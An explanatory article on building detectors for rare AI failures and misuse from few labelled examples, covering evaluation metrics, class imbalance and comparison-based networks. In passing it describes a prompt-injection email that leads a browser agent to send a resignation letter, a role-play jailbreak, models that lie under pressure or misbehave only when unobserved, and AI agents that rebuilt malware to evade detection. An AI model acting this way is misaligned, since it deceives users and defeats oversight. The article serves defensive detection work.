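# Detecting rare AI failures and misuse from few examples

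## The detection problem and its terms

Detecting rare failures in AI systems means finding the few cases, among a large volume of ordinary use, in which a system went wrong or somebody misused it. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in words, or agents, which are language models that can also call tools such as a mail client, a web browser or a payment service. Providers handle far more conversations than people could read, so they rely on automatic detectors. The developer of a new detector often has only a handful of confirmed cases and thousands or millions of normal ones.

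### What a detector looks for

The most obvious target is a misuse request, in which a user asks for help with something harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users; a request to write the code or the flirtatious messages for such an app would be a misuse request. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model past its safeguards. For example, a user whom the model has refused a recipe for poison might ask for a scene in which a chemist dictates the recipe to an apprentice. The two categories overlap, but many people ask for harmful things without disguising the request, and safety testers write jailbreaks as part of their work.

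Attackers can also reach agents through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent will read while working for someone else. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example that the company's own automated attacker found in its browser agent. The attacker puts an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the CEO. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email during the task and sends the resignation letter.

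A model can answer dishonestly without an attacker. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, separates dishonest answers from mistakes by first asking neutral questions to establish what a model takes to be true, and then pressuring it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) gives an example in which the neutral question asks what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the pressure prompt adds that the user's boss says 1905 and that the assistant must agree. A model that answers 1905 under pressure is dishonest if it gave the correct year, 1889, to the neutral question, but only wrong if it answered 1905 both times.

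The last target is the step at which an agent's work goes wrong. For example, an agent looking for a price might open the right web page but overlook the figure and guess, and every later step then builds on the guess. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines an action in a failed run as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one, and letting the rest of the run follow from the correction, would make the run succeed. If there are several such actions, the earliest counts.

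In each of these settings, a positive is an example of the failure or misuse sought, and a negative is any other example. An example may be a message, an answer, a single step, or a whole trace, which is the record of an agent's messages, tool calls and their results. This choice changes the prevalence, the share of all examples that are positive, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret without knowing which unit was counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These are signs of distress in people rather than model failures, but the choice of unit affects both kinds of estimate in the same way.

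### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

Most detectors give each case a score and flag the case if its score is at or above a chosen threshold. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, mainly set the threshold at the score that 80% of the positives in the training data reach. A lower threshold would catch more hijacked agents but also flag more agents that were not hijacked.

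Suppose that a provider runs a detector over 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are positive, a prevalence of 0.1%. At the chosen threshold the results might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Negative | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of positives that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. Precision depends on prevalence. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 99%.

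Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is nearly useless here. The detector in the table makes 98,981 correct decisions (99.0%), while a detector that never fires makes 99,900 (99.9%) and finds nothing. An ordinary classifier can also end up never firing. SAS's *Detecting Rare Cases* gives an example with the same proportions, 100 frauds among 100,000 card transactions, and notes that quite possibly no transaction will have an estimated probability of fraud above one half. A rule that flags any transaction more likely to be fraudulent than not would then flag nothing.

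Recall, precision and the false-positive rate are all measured at a single threshold. To evaluate the scores themselves, researchers use measures that cover every threshold. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Prevalence does not affect AUROC, because recall is calculated only from positives and the false-positive rate only from negatives.

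AUROC is convenient but easy to misread, because it averages over all thresholds, while a provider with millions of normal cases has to use strict ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for an activation probe, a small classifier that works on a language model's internal activations, tested on agents that falsify things. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the positive traces. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%.

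AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, uses precision where AUROC uses the false-positive rate, so it changes with prevalence. Random scores give an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence. A value of 0.4 is therefore worse than chance on a half-and-half test set but about forty times chance when 1% of cases are positive. Wadhwa and Nath (2026) report only AUPRC in *TripletAD*, arguing that it is more informative under heavy imbalance. Abbasi and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned that preference, and report both AUPRC and AUROC. AUPRC and precision figures from test sets with different prevalence are not directly comparable. In the eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets.

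### Few positives, a low share of positives, and varied positives

The common explanation that a detection problem is hard "because positives are rare" covers separate difficulties with different remedies. Numbers help distinguish them.

A dataset of ten positives and ten negatives is balanced, so accuracy is a reasonable measure and the negatives don't outweigh the positives in training. But ten positives leave much unknown about what other positives can look like, and with ten negatives, the false-positive rate can only be measured in steps of 10%.

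If the same ten positives are among 100,000 negatives, the prevalence falls to about 0.01%. The developer knows much more about normal behaviour but no more about the positives. Tyagi and Heimersheim study a similar situation, with one to ten positives and, in one task, 1,750 negatives.

With 10,000 positives among 100 million negatives, the prevalence is again about 0.01%, but the developer has a thousand times as many examples to learn from. Positives are no longer scarce, though the data are still imbalanced, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would still raise about a million false alarms against at most 10,000 true ones.

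*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) gives the distinction a mathematical basis. Logistic regression is a standard method that estimates the probability of a positive from a weighted sum of a case's features. When positives are a fixed share of the data, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the total number of examples. Wang proved that when positives become a vanishing share, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁ instead, where n₁ is the number of positives. Going from 10 positives to 10,000 at the same prevalence should cut the error by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000, but adding negatives to the same ten positives would not have that effect. The theorem covers only logistic regression and assumes that the number of positives grows without limit, so it is only a guide when there are ten positives.

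Real datasets also show that a higher prevalence can come with fewer rare cases. Wadhwa and Nath use a set of card transactions with 492 frauds, a prevalence of 0.17%, and a set of speech recordings with 61 anomalies, a prevalence of 1.65%. The speech data have nearly ten times the prevalence but only about one-eighth as many rare cases.

The terminology is not settled. *Foundations of Imbalanced Learning* uses "absolute rarity" to mean having too few examples of the smaller class to learn its boundary. *A Survey on Small Sample Imbalance Problem* (Zhao, Gui and colleagues, 2025) applies "small sample" only to datasets that are small overall, so ten positives among 100,000 negatives might not qualify. Wang's result suggests that the number of positives matters most for a detector.

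Even a large set of positives may include few or no examples of a particular kind. Ten thousand positives from one attack template teach a detector about only that template, and 10,000 spread over a thousand kinds average ten of each. A common class can also contain a rare subclass. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2019), a study of images, found that only 377 of 5,842 handwritten fours in a well-known training set had the closed, triangular form.

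Deception by language models seems to be mixed in the same way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that one universal probe improved the area under the curve by 0.032, whereas matching a probe to each type of deception would have improved it by 0.108. The researchers matched the probes with hindsight, so 0.108 is an upper bound, though their tests on synthetic data suggest that a developer who knows the type in advance can reach it.

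Future positives may also differ from all past ones, sometimes because attackers adapt to the detector. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose AI agents watched for security products that recognised the operator's malware, then rebuilt the malware until those products no longer recognised it. Even a large number of examples from the previous version is of limited use against such an operator.

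### Why confirmed cases are scarce

Some of the events are uncommon. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that misaligned behaviour may be uncommon either because training has removed it or because the model misbehaves only rarely, or only when it expects not to be caught. They are preparing for the second possibility, in which a low count does not show that the model is safe.

Some AI failures and misuse go unreported. People who get past a model's safeguards have no reason to tell the provider, and people misled by a model may never find out. Known cases also stay private because conversations and traces contain personal and commercial data. Researchers outside the companies often work with substitute data. For example, Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 traces generated by a language model.

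Labelling cases also takes expert time, and the labels can remain uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours locating the decisive errors in 184 failures, nearly half an hour per failure in total, and were still unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before they conferred. Mental health clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A known case may also lack the detail needed for a full analysis. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and said in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* that these were only the banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

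### From examples to alerts

Work on a detector starts with a written definition of what counts as a positive and of the unit to classify, followed by labelling, mostly by hand. The developer divides the labelled cases into a support set, the few examples given to the detector, and a query set, the examples used to test it. In an N-shot test, the detector has N labelled positives of the kind it must find. In the phrase "N-way-K-shot", common in image recognition research, N is instead the number of classes and K the number of examples of each. Billion Polak, Prusa and Khoshgoftaar, in *Low-shot learning and class imbalance*, reserve "low-shot" for classes that were absent from training. They would treat a classifier trained directly on ten positives as a case of class imbalance, though even severe cases of class imbalance normally have hundreds of positives.

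A detector often works from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an input so that similar inputs lie close together. Wadhwa and Nath, for instance, start with the 768 numbers that an existing language model produces for each text and train a small network to reduce them to 32, so that anomalies lie near each other and away from normal cases. This method, learning by comparison, suits small support sets because each positive can be used in many comparisons. A developer can also train an activation probe or use a language-model judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether a case is positive. If the support set is too small for any of these methods, the developer can look for more positives or create them.

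The next steps are to test the detector on the query set and choose a threshold, which determines how many alerts people will have to read. The detector then runs on traffic that may contain tools, subjects and attacks missing from its examples. In the setup that Abbasi and colleagues study, the detector scores each session after it ends and an alert sends the session to an analyst, so the detector can find a hijack but not prevent it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators review the suspicious activity, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts.

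Many detectors grow by adding confirmed alerts to the support set. These additions are biased toward cases the existing detector could already find. The positives it missed stay in the pool of supposed negatives, and the next round of training may treat them as normal. Wadhwa and Nath partly allow for this with a training rule that never pushes the score of any particular normal example to zero and only requires anomalies to score higher than normal cases on average.

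## Detectors that learn to compare examples

An ordinary classifier learns a boundary between positives and negatives, and ten positives are too few to determine most of it. A developer can instead train a network to tell whether two examples are of the same kind, then use it to compare each new case with the few known positives.

### How a Siamese network works

To start training, the developer pairs two labelled examples, x₁ and x₂, and labels the pair y = 1 if they are of the same kind and y = 0 if they are not. Two jailbreaks would get the label 1, and a jailbreak paired with a request for a recipe would get 0.

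A Siamese network uses a single encoder, f, to convert each example into an embedding. Diagrams usually show two identical networks side by side, which explains the name, but the two share the same weights throughout training. Identical inputs therefore always get identical embeddings, and the order of the two examples makes no difference.

The network then measures the distance between the embeddings, d = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖. The contrastive loss combines that distance with the label to give a penalty:

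L = y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²

The first term applies only to pairs of the same kind, and its penalty grows with the distance between them. The second applies only to pairs of different kinds, and its penalty falls to zero once the distance reaches the margin, m. With a margin of 1, a same-kind pair at a distance of 0.3 has a penalty of 0.09, while a different-kind pair at the same distance has a penalty of 0.49. A different-kind pair at a distance of 1.2 has no penalty, so training pushes apart only the unlike examples that are still too close together.

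After training, the developer runs the encoder over the known positives and stores their embeddings as references. To classify a new case, the detector encodes it, measures its distance to the references and flags it if the distance is small enough. If an analyst confirms a new kind of attack, the developer can add its embedding to the references without retraining the encoder.

### From signatures to one-shot recognition

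The design comes from *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, in which Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) at AT&T Bell Laboratories set out to verify signatures written on a pen tablet. They wanted a model of each person's signature small enough to fit on a credit card's magnetic strip. They trained the network on up to 7,701 pairs of signatures. Half the pairs were two genuine signatures from the same person, and the rest combined a genuine signature with a forgery or another person's signature. They compared the two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, with a target of 1 for genuine pairs and about −1 for the others.

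The system compared each new signature with a statistical model of the person's last six. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, it accepted 95.5% of 532 genuine signatures. The stored examples were genuine signatures, which are the negatives in a search for forgeries. Negatives alone are enough here because one person's signature varies little. Normal use of a language model varies enormously, so a misuse detector generally needs reference examples of misuse, or of both misuse and normal use.

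In 2015 Gregory Koch, Richard Zemel and Ruslan Salakhutdinov applied the design to one-shot image recognition. They trained a network to tell whether two images showed the same handwritten character, then tested it on alphabets that were not in its training data. For each test image, the network picked the most similar of 20 reference images, each showing a different character. It was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The network had learned to compare characters in general, and a developer facing a new kind of attack would want a detector that can compare attacks in the same way.

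*Dynamic Spectrum Matching with One-shot Learning* (Liu, Gibson and colleagues, 2018) compared a trained Siamese network with two plain distance measures at identifying minerals from patterns of scattered light. Each mineral had one reference example, and none of the tested minerals had appeared in training. On raw measurements, the network scored 0.901 and the better distance measure scored 0.525. After a standard correction for background signal, the scores were 0.886 and 0.833. Most of the network's advantage had come from learning to ignore irrelevant variation, so it shrank once the correction removed that variation. Developers who start with a good pretrained encoder should therefore check how well plain distances between its outputs work before they train anything.

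The same study suggests that comparison helps most when data are scarce. On minerals that were in the training data, the Siamese network was right 85.0% of the time on raw measurements, compared with 70.5% for a small ordinary network. When Liu and colleagues added artificially varied copies of the training examples, a larger ordinary network was slightly more accurate than the Siamese network (93.3% versus 92.1%).

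### Using one, five or ten references

When a detector has several references, the developer must choose how to combine the distances to them, and the choice can change the decision. Suppose a new case lies at distances of 0.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 from five known jailbreaks, and the threshold is 0.5. A detector that uses the nearest reference flags the case. One that takes a majority vote does not, because only one of the five references is within the threshold. One that uses the average distance does not flag it either, because the average is 0.9.

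The nearest-reference rule works well when the positives are of many kinds, because a new case has to resemble only one of them. However, a single harmless conversation mislabelled as a jailbreak will make the detector flag everything near it. At a fixed threshold, adding a reference also never removes flags and may add both true and false ones, so the developer has to choose a new threshold when going from one reference to ten. With ten references, the average distance to the nearest two or three is a reasonable compromise.

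Averaging all the references reduces the influence of any unusual one. If the references scatter independently around a common centre, the typical error in estimating that centre from N references is proportional to 1/√N. The error is about 45% as large with five references as with one, and about 32% as large with ten.

### Triplets and prototypes

The contrastive loss penalises any distance between two examples of the same kind, however far away everything else is. The triplet loss looks at relative distances instead. It uses an anchor a, an example p of the same class and an example n of the other class:

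L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

The triplet loss is zero once the negative example n is farther from the anchor a than the positive example p is, by at least the margin. With a margin of 1, for example, the loss is zero if p is at a distance of 0.8 from a and n is at 2.0, but the contrastive loss would still pull a and p together. Triplet training therefore lets positives differ from one another, which is useful for failures that take several forms.

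Wadhwa and Nath used a Siamese network to flag grey-market transactions, in which goods are sold outside the manufacturer's authorised channels. The detector, covered by a US patent issued in January 2026, learned from pairs of records labelled similar or dissimilar and classified a new record by its similarity to a set of known anomalies. It treated unlabelled records as normal, so training pushed any undetected anomalies among them away from the known anomalies they should resemble. Their later method, TripletAD, learns from triplets and adds a layer that outputs a score, so it doesn't need stored examples for comparison.

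Prototypical networks, which Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced in 2017, replace the separate references with their average:

c = (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N)) / N

The detector computes a prototype for each class, c₊ for positives and c₋ for negatives, and converts a new case's distances to them, d₊ and d₋, into a probability:

P(positive) = exp(−d₊) / (exp(−d₊) + exp(−d₋))

A case closer to the positive prototype than to the normal one gets a probability above one half. Unlike a fixed distance threshold, this rule also uses the case's distance from the normal prototype. A strange but harmless conversation may be far from both prototypes but still closer to the normal one.

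The rule is closely related to an ordinary classifier. If z is the embedding of the new case and the distances are squared Euclidean distances, then

d₋ − d₊ = 2z·(c₊ − c₋) + ‖c₋‖² − ‖c₊‖²

The prototype rule's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding plus a constant, as in logistic regression. Logistic regression adjusts the weights to separate the training examples, whereas the prototype rule computes them from the difference between the two class averages. With ten positives, the prototype rule is less prone to overfitting, but it cannot adapt to how the examples in each class are spread.

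### What the pairs contain

In a dataset with 10 positives and 10,000 negatives, fewer than one pair in a million consists of two positives. The dataset has 45 pairs of positives (10 × 9 / 2), 100,000 mixed pairs (10 × 10,000), and 49,995,000 pairs of negatives (10,000 × 9,999 / 2).

Each of the 100,000 mixed pairs contains one of the same ten positives. Training on these pairs teaches the detector how those ten cases differ from 10,000 normal ones, which helps it learn what to leave alone. It doesn't teach the detector what an eleventh positive might look like. If all ten jailbreaks ask for a fictional scene, pairing them with normal requests can't teach the network about a jailbreak written in cipher.

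Doubling the negatives from 10,000 to 20,000 would give 200,000 mixed pairs but still only 45 pairs of positives. Doubling the positives from 10 to 20 instead would also give 200,000 mixed pairs, but with 190 pairs of positives and ten new cases to learn from. Wang's theorem that the error of logistic regression depends on the number of positives also suggests that extra positives help more than extra negatives, though it does not cover networks trained on pairs.

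Pairing also multiplies labeling errors. With 10 positives and 10,000 negatives, each positive appears in 9 of the 45 positive pairs and in 10,000 mixed pairs. One example wrongly labeled positive therefore affects a fifth of the pairs from which the network learns what positives have in common.

The 50 million negative pairs can overwhelm the others. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem with 100 minerals and ten measurements of each, which give about 5,000 same-kind pairs and 500,000 different-kind pairs. They warn that the network may learn to answer "different" every time, so they draw equal numbers of each kind of pair. With two classes, it is also unclear whether two negatives should count as the same kind, since a request for a poem and a request to fix a bug have little in common except that both are harmless.

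The mineral task also differs from detecting a rare failure because a network trained on 100 minerals can learn from all of them what makes two examples the same kind, then apply that to a new mineral. If the training data is one set of jailbreaks and a large amount of normal traffic, the network has only the 45 positive pairs to learn this from. Comparison is therefore most promising for a developer who has many examples of other kinds of failure and only a few of the new one.

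### Sentence encoders and SetFit

For text, much of the training happens long before anyone collects examples of a particular failure. Sentence encoders, which are language models that convert a sentence or short passage into an embedding, learn from large numbers of text pairs. Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych introduced in 2019, made the Siamese design a common way to build these encoders.

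SetFit, a method that Lewis Tunstall and colleagues published in 2022, adapts such an encoder to a new task in two stages. The developer first fine-tunes the encoder on pairs of the few labelled examples, so that its embeddings of texts from the same class become more similar and those of texts from different classes become less similar. The developer then encodes the examples again and trains a logistic regression on the new embeddings. Ten positives and ten negatives provide 90 same-class pairs and 100 mixed pairs for fine-tuning, compared with 20 examples for a classifier trained directly.

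On a set of customer reviews, SetFit with eight labelled examples per class was competitive with a large language model fine-tuned on about 3,000 examples. The task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and people usually express such opinions openly and in similar words. Jailbreak writers try to avoid recognisable wording, so eight examples per class would probably work less well for detecting jailbreaks.

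### An early test on network attacks

Computer security researchers tried one-shot detection before language-model agents existed. In *Leveraging Siamese Networks for One-Shot Intrusion Detection Model*, Hindy, Tachtatzis and colleagues (2020) used three public datasets, each containing normal network traffic and four classes of attack. In each experiment they left one attack class out of training, then supplied labelled examples of it to simulate a new type of attack.

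The network classified each connection by comparing it with one random example from each of the five classes and choosing the class of the closest one. Hindy and colleagues repeated this between 1 and 30 times with new random examples and took the most common answer. The table gives the share of the new attacks that the network assigned to the correct class and the share of normal traffic it assigned to any attack. The first four rows come from the CICIDS2017 dataset and the rest from NSL-KDD.

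| Attack left out of training | Recall, 1 example | Recall, 5 examples | Recall, 30 examples | Normal traffic flagged, 30 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (Hulk) | 91% | 95% | 95% | 24% |
| Password guessing, FTP | 60% | 70% | 78% | 13% |
| Password guessing, SSH | 64% | 73% | 78% | 20% |
| Denial of service (Slowloris) | 51% | 67% | 73% | 10% |
| Denial of service (all types) | 67% | 79% | 85% | 7% |
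| Remote-to-local | 46% | 46% | 48% | 12% |
| User-to-root | 34% | 33% | 28% | 21% |
| Probing | 19% | 9% | 3% | 9% |

Most of the improvement from extra examples came from the first five. For probing, in which an attacker scans a network for weaknesses, more examples made the result worse. Voting strengthens the most common answer, and for probing that answer was wrong. The detector mistook most probes for other attacks. With five examples, it labelled 43% of them denial of service and 28% normal, so it would have caught 72% if it only had to flag attacks. That may be enough if the analyst doesn't need to know the type of attack.

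New references can also make the network worse at recognising classes it handled well. When denial-of-service attacks were left out of training and added afterwards, the network labelled 55% of the probes in NSL-KDD as denial of service. Recall for probing was 43%, compared with 90% when remote-to-local attacks were left out instead.

Three features of the test make the results look better than a developer with a few examples should expect. The reference examples changed from one test case to the next and came from a pool containing half of the new class. The one-example column is therefore an average over many possible references, whereas a developer with a single example must use it every time. Each class also supplied 6,000 test cases, so four-fifths of the test traffic was hostile, although 90.5% of CICIDS2017 is normal traffic. Finally, one class in NSL-KDD has only 52 examples, so its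 6,000 test cases must include many repeats. Hindy and colleagues measured the accuracy of about 75% to 86% that they report for the first and last groups of attacks on this artificial mixture. The share of normal traffic flagged, between 7% and 24% in the table, is more informative, and it would be far too high for a busy network.

### Prototypes for jailbreaks

JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference) uses learned comparison to detect jailbreaks of language models. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) fine-tuned a general-purpose sentence encoder on about 16,000 pairs of texts. A pair counted as similar if both texts were harmful or both were harmless, and as dissimilar otherwise. The loss rewards the encoder for making similar pairs more alike than dissimilar pairs, without setting a target distance.

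They then grouped the harmful examples into 4 to 12 clusters, did the same for the harmless ones, and used the average of each cluster as a prototype. For a new text, JDPI measures the distances to the nearest harmful prototype and the nearest harmless one, and puts both into a formula like the one above. Qiu and Li compared this rule with logistic regression on the same embeddings, using four benchmarks: two of prompts, one of question-and-answer pairs and one of attacks spread over several turns.

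| Benchmark | JDPI's gain from fine-tuning (points) | JDPI accuracy | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (prompts) | 14.8 | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| WildJailbreak (prompts) | 16.5 | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| BeaverTailsQA (questions and answers) | 9.1 | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| TomGibbs (complete prompts) | 18.0 | 89.7% | 95.3% |

Fine-tuning also improved the classifier, by 3.8 to 12.6 points. The two methods nearly tied on the two prompt benchmarks, and the classifier did better on the others. Once the encoder separates the classes well, the choice between prototypes and a trained boundary seems to matter little, as the algebra suggests.

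The result is weak evidence about detecting rare harms from a handful of examples, because JDPI used about 15,800 labelled examples on WildGuardMix and about 1,500 on TomGibbs, and between 52% and 63% of the test cases were harmful. Qiu and Li stress that JDPI needs 66% to 75% fewer labels than the classifier, which is because they gave the classifier a separate training set, with 36,000 examples on the three larger benchmarks. A logistic regression trained on the examples that JDPI used for its prototypes would have needed no more labels than JDPI.

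JDPI did much better than the classifier when Qiu and Li replayed the TomGibbs conversations turn by turn, counting a conversation as flagged if any turn set off the detector. With the earlier user turns included, JDPI missed 4.2% of harmful conversations and flagged 22% of harmless ones, while the classifier flagged every conversation. The thresholds may explain much of the difference, because both were chosen on complete prompts and an earlier version of JDPI with a lower threshold had also flagged everything.

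### Matching an agent's plan to its task

Comparison can also work without confirmed failures in training if a normal case has two parts that should match. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) compares the task a user gave an agent with the steps the agent plans to take. One network converts the task into 128 numbers. Another processes the steps in order and also produces 128 numbers, from which a decoder tries to reconstruct the steps. Advani calls the model Siamese, but its two networks have different structures, so they do not share weights as Bromley's did.

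Training combines a triplet loss with a penalty for poor reconstruction. In each triplet, the task is the anchor, its own plan is the matching example, and a plan for another task in the same batch is the non-matching one. The triplet loss teaches the model which plans suit which tasks, and the reconstruction penalty teaches it what a well-formed plan looks like. All 5,752 training plans were normal. Advani needed faulty plans only to choose the threshold and test the model, and had GPT-5 create them by inserting one to three wrong steps into good plans. For example, GPT-5 added a step to search for new apps to download to a telecom plan about roaming charges.

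On a test set of 836 such plans and 1,000 normal ones, the model had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.91, which implies that it flagged roughly one normal plan in twenty. On the validation data, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the triplet loss alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. The F1 score fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with eleven or more, because the model has to fit every plan into 128 numbers, whatever its length.

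Advani also found that the model caught 86% of 3,802 failures from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures from logs of multi-agent systems. Neither set contains normal plans, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. These logs also come from systems absent from the training data, so the model may have flagged some for being unfamiliar rather than wrong.

Learning from mismatched tasks and plans also may not teach a detector to catch subtle errors. A plan for another task is usually obviously wrong, as are many of the steps that GPT-5 inserted. But an agent that chooses the right tool and enters the wrong account number produces a plan that fits its task very well.

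### Where comparison breaks

All of these methods assume that positives resemble one another more than they resemble normal cases. Using a single prototype also requires the positives to surround one centre. Suppose that half of the known positives lie at +3 on some scale and half at −3, so their average is 0. If normal cases also lie at 0, the detector will flag them and miss the positives. Using several prototypes solves this only if there are enough examples for each. Ten positives of four kinds leave only two or three per prototype, in which case comparing each new case with its nearest reference may work better.

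Training can add to the problem because it treats a role-play jailbreak and a cipher jailbreak as the same kind. With few examples, the encoder may group them by an accidental feature, such as their length. Separating the kinds more sharply doesn't necessarily help. Qiu and Li ran further rounds of training to push the clusters of harmful examples apart. On WildGuardMix the clusters became far more distinct, but JDPI's AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961, and on BeaverTailsQA it fell from 0.877 to 0.833. The extra training blurred the boundary between harmful and harmless text.

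Unrepresentative reference examples cause a different failure. Hindy and colleagues ran their experiment on an old dataset of network traffic and on a cleaned version without the duplicates. When denial of service was the new attack, recall with five examples was 40% on the old data and 79% on the cleaned data. They attribute the difference to better reference examples, though the cleaning changed the training data too. On the old data, going from 1 example to 30 left recall at about 40%, since drawing more examples from a poor pool does not make the pool more varied. Confirmed cases of AI misuse may be just as unrepresentative, because they are biased toward what existing detectors can already find.

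The hardest problem for text is that examples can share a topic but differ in intention. Sentence encoders place texts with related meanings close together, so a toxicology student's question may lie very near a poisoner's. TomGibbs includes conversations that use harmful vocabulary for a harmless purpose. Given the conversation history, JDPI flagged 45% of these and none of the completely harmless conversations. Given only one turn at a time, it flagged 75% and 29%, respectively.

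Fine-tuning can teach an encoder to compare examples by more than their vocabulary if the training pairs require it. WildJailbreak contains harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, and JDPI wrongly flagged only 4.9% of them after training on thousands of labelled examples of that type. A developer with ten positives and a random sample of ordinary traffic would have almost no harmless examples that resemble the positives, and would need to find or write harmless conversations on the same subjects.

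## Training when normal examples outnumber failures

Ordinary negatives are easy to collect, so a developer usually trains on far more negatives than positives. Neural networks train on small random batches of examples, adjusting their weights after each one. If 1% of the examples are positive, a batch of 32 has a 72% chance of containing no positives and only about a 4% chance of containing at least two, the minimum for comparing one positive with another. Larger batches help, since only 8% of batches of 256 contain no positives, but at a prevalence of 0.1% that share rises to 77%.

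The loss is also dominated by negatives at first. Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, a penalty of −log(p) for each positive and −log(1 − p) for each negative, where p is the classifier's estimated probability that the example is positive. If 1% of examples are positive, a classifier that starts by assigning 50% to everything has an average loss of 0.69, and 99% of that loss comes from negatives. It can cut the loss to 0.056 by assigning 1% to everything, without learning what distinguishes positives from negatives. Positives then account for about four-fifths of the remaining loss, but they appear in few batches, so progress is slow and erratic.

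Imbalance does less harm when individual features are informative. In the card transactions, where 0.17% are frauds, a single column ranks frauds above normal transactions with an AUROC of 0.933. Wadhwa and Nath report that CatBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, reached an AUPRC of 0.866 on these data with its default settings, while their own method for rare anomalies reached 0.773. The individual numbers in an embedding are less informative. The best one has an AUROC of 0.674 in the speech embeddings and between 0.70 and 0.75 in five of the text datasets.

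### Weights, copies and balanced batches

The simplest remedy is to multiply the loss of every positive by a class weight, such as 99 at a prevalence of 1%. If the classifier fits the data well, this multiplies the odds it assigns to the positive class by 99. A conversation with a 1% chance of being a jailbreak then gets a probability of 50%, and one with a 10% chance gets 92%. The ranking of the conversations stays the same, so the developer could get the same alerts from an unweighted classifier by lowering the threshold from 50% to 1%. Weights can still stop a neural network from learning early in training to label everything negative, but they have no effect in a batch without positives.

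Oversampling repeats the positives. On average, it has the same effect on the loss as a class weight, but it also puts positives in more batches. A balanced batch reserves half its places for positives, so the network can compare the two classes each time. With ten positives and a batch of 256, each positive fills about 13 places, and a network that sees the same ten positives in every batch may memorise them.

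Undersampling, which discards normal examples, mainly increases false alarms. In *Few-Shot Network Intrusion Detection Using Online Triplet Mining*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 160 examples of each of four network attacks and varied the number of normal records. The detector flagged 0.46% of normal test traffic when trained with 1,000 normal records, but only 0.006% with 20,000. The share of attacks it caught fell slightly, from about 87% to 84%.

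Some early security researchers turned to learned comparison because they were dissatisfied with these remedies. In *I-SiamIDS*, Bedi, Gupta and Jindal (2020) objected that oversampling causes overfitting, undersampling discards information, and artificial positives may not represent real ones. They left the training data unbalanced and passed each network record through up to three classifiers: a set of decision trees, a Siamese network and an ordinary neural network. They treated a record as an attack if any classifier flagged it.

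Of 22,544 test records, the trees flagged 9,031, the Siamese network flagged 2,791 of the rest, and the last network flagged another 192. The remaining 10,530 passed as normal, but only 9,711 records in the test set were normal, so the system missed at least 819 attacks. False alarms also add up across the stages. Three independent classifiers that each flag 1% of normal traffic would together flag about 3%. Bedi and colleagues accepted this because they considered a missed intrusion much more dangerous than a false alarm, but 57% of their test records were attacks. In ordinary traffic, where attacks are rarer, the false alarms would be a much bigger problem.

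### Training on balanced batches, deciding with unbalanced references

A classifier trained on balanced batches behaves as if half of all cases were positive, so it flags too many cases. Wilkie and colleagues avoid this by using balanced batches only to train an encoder, then classifying cases by comparing them with unbalanced data.

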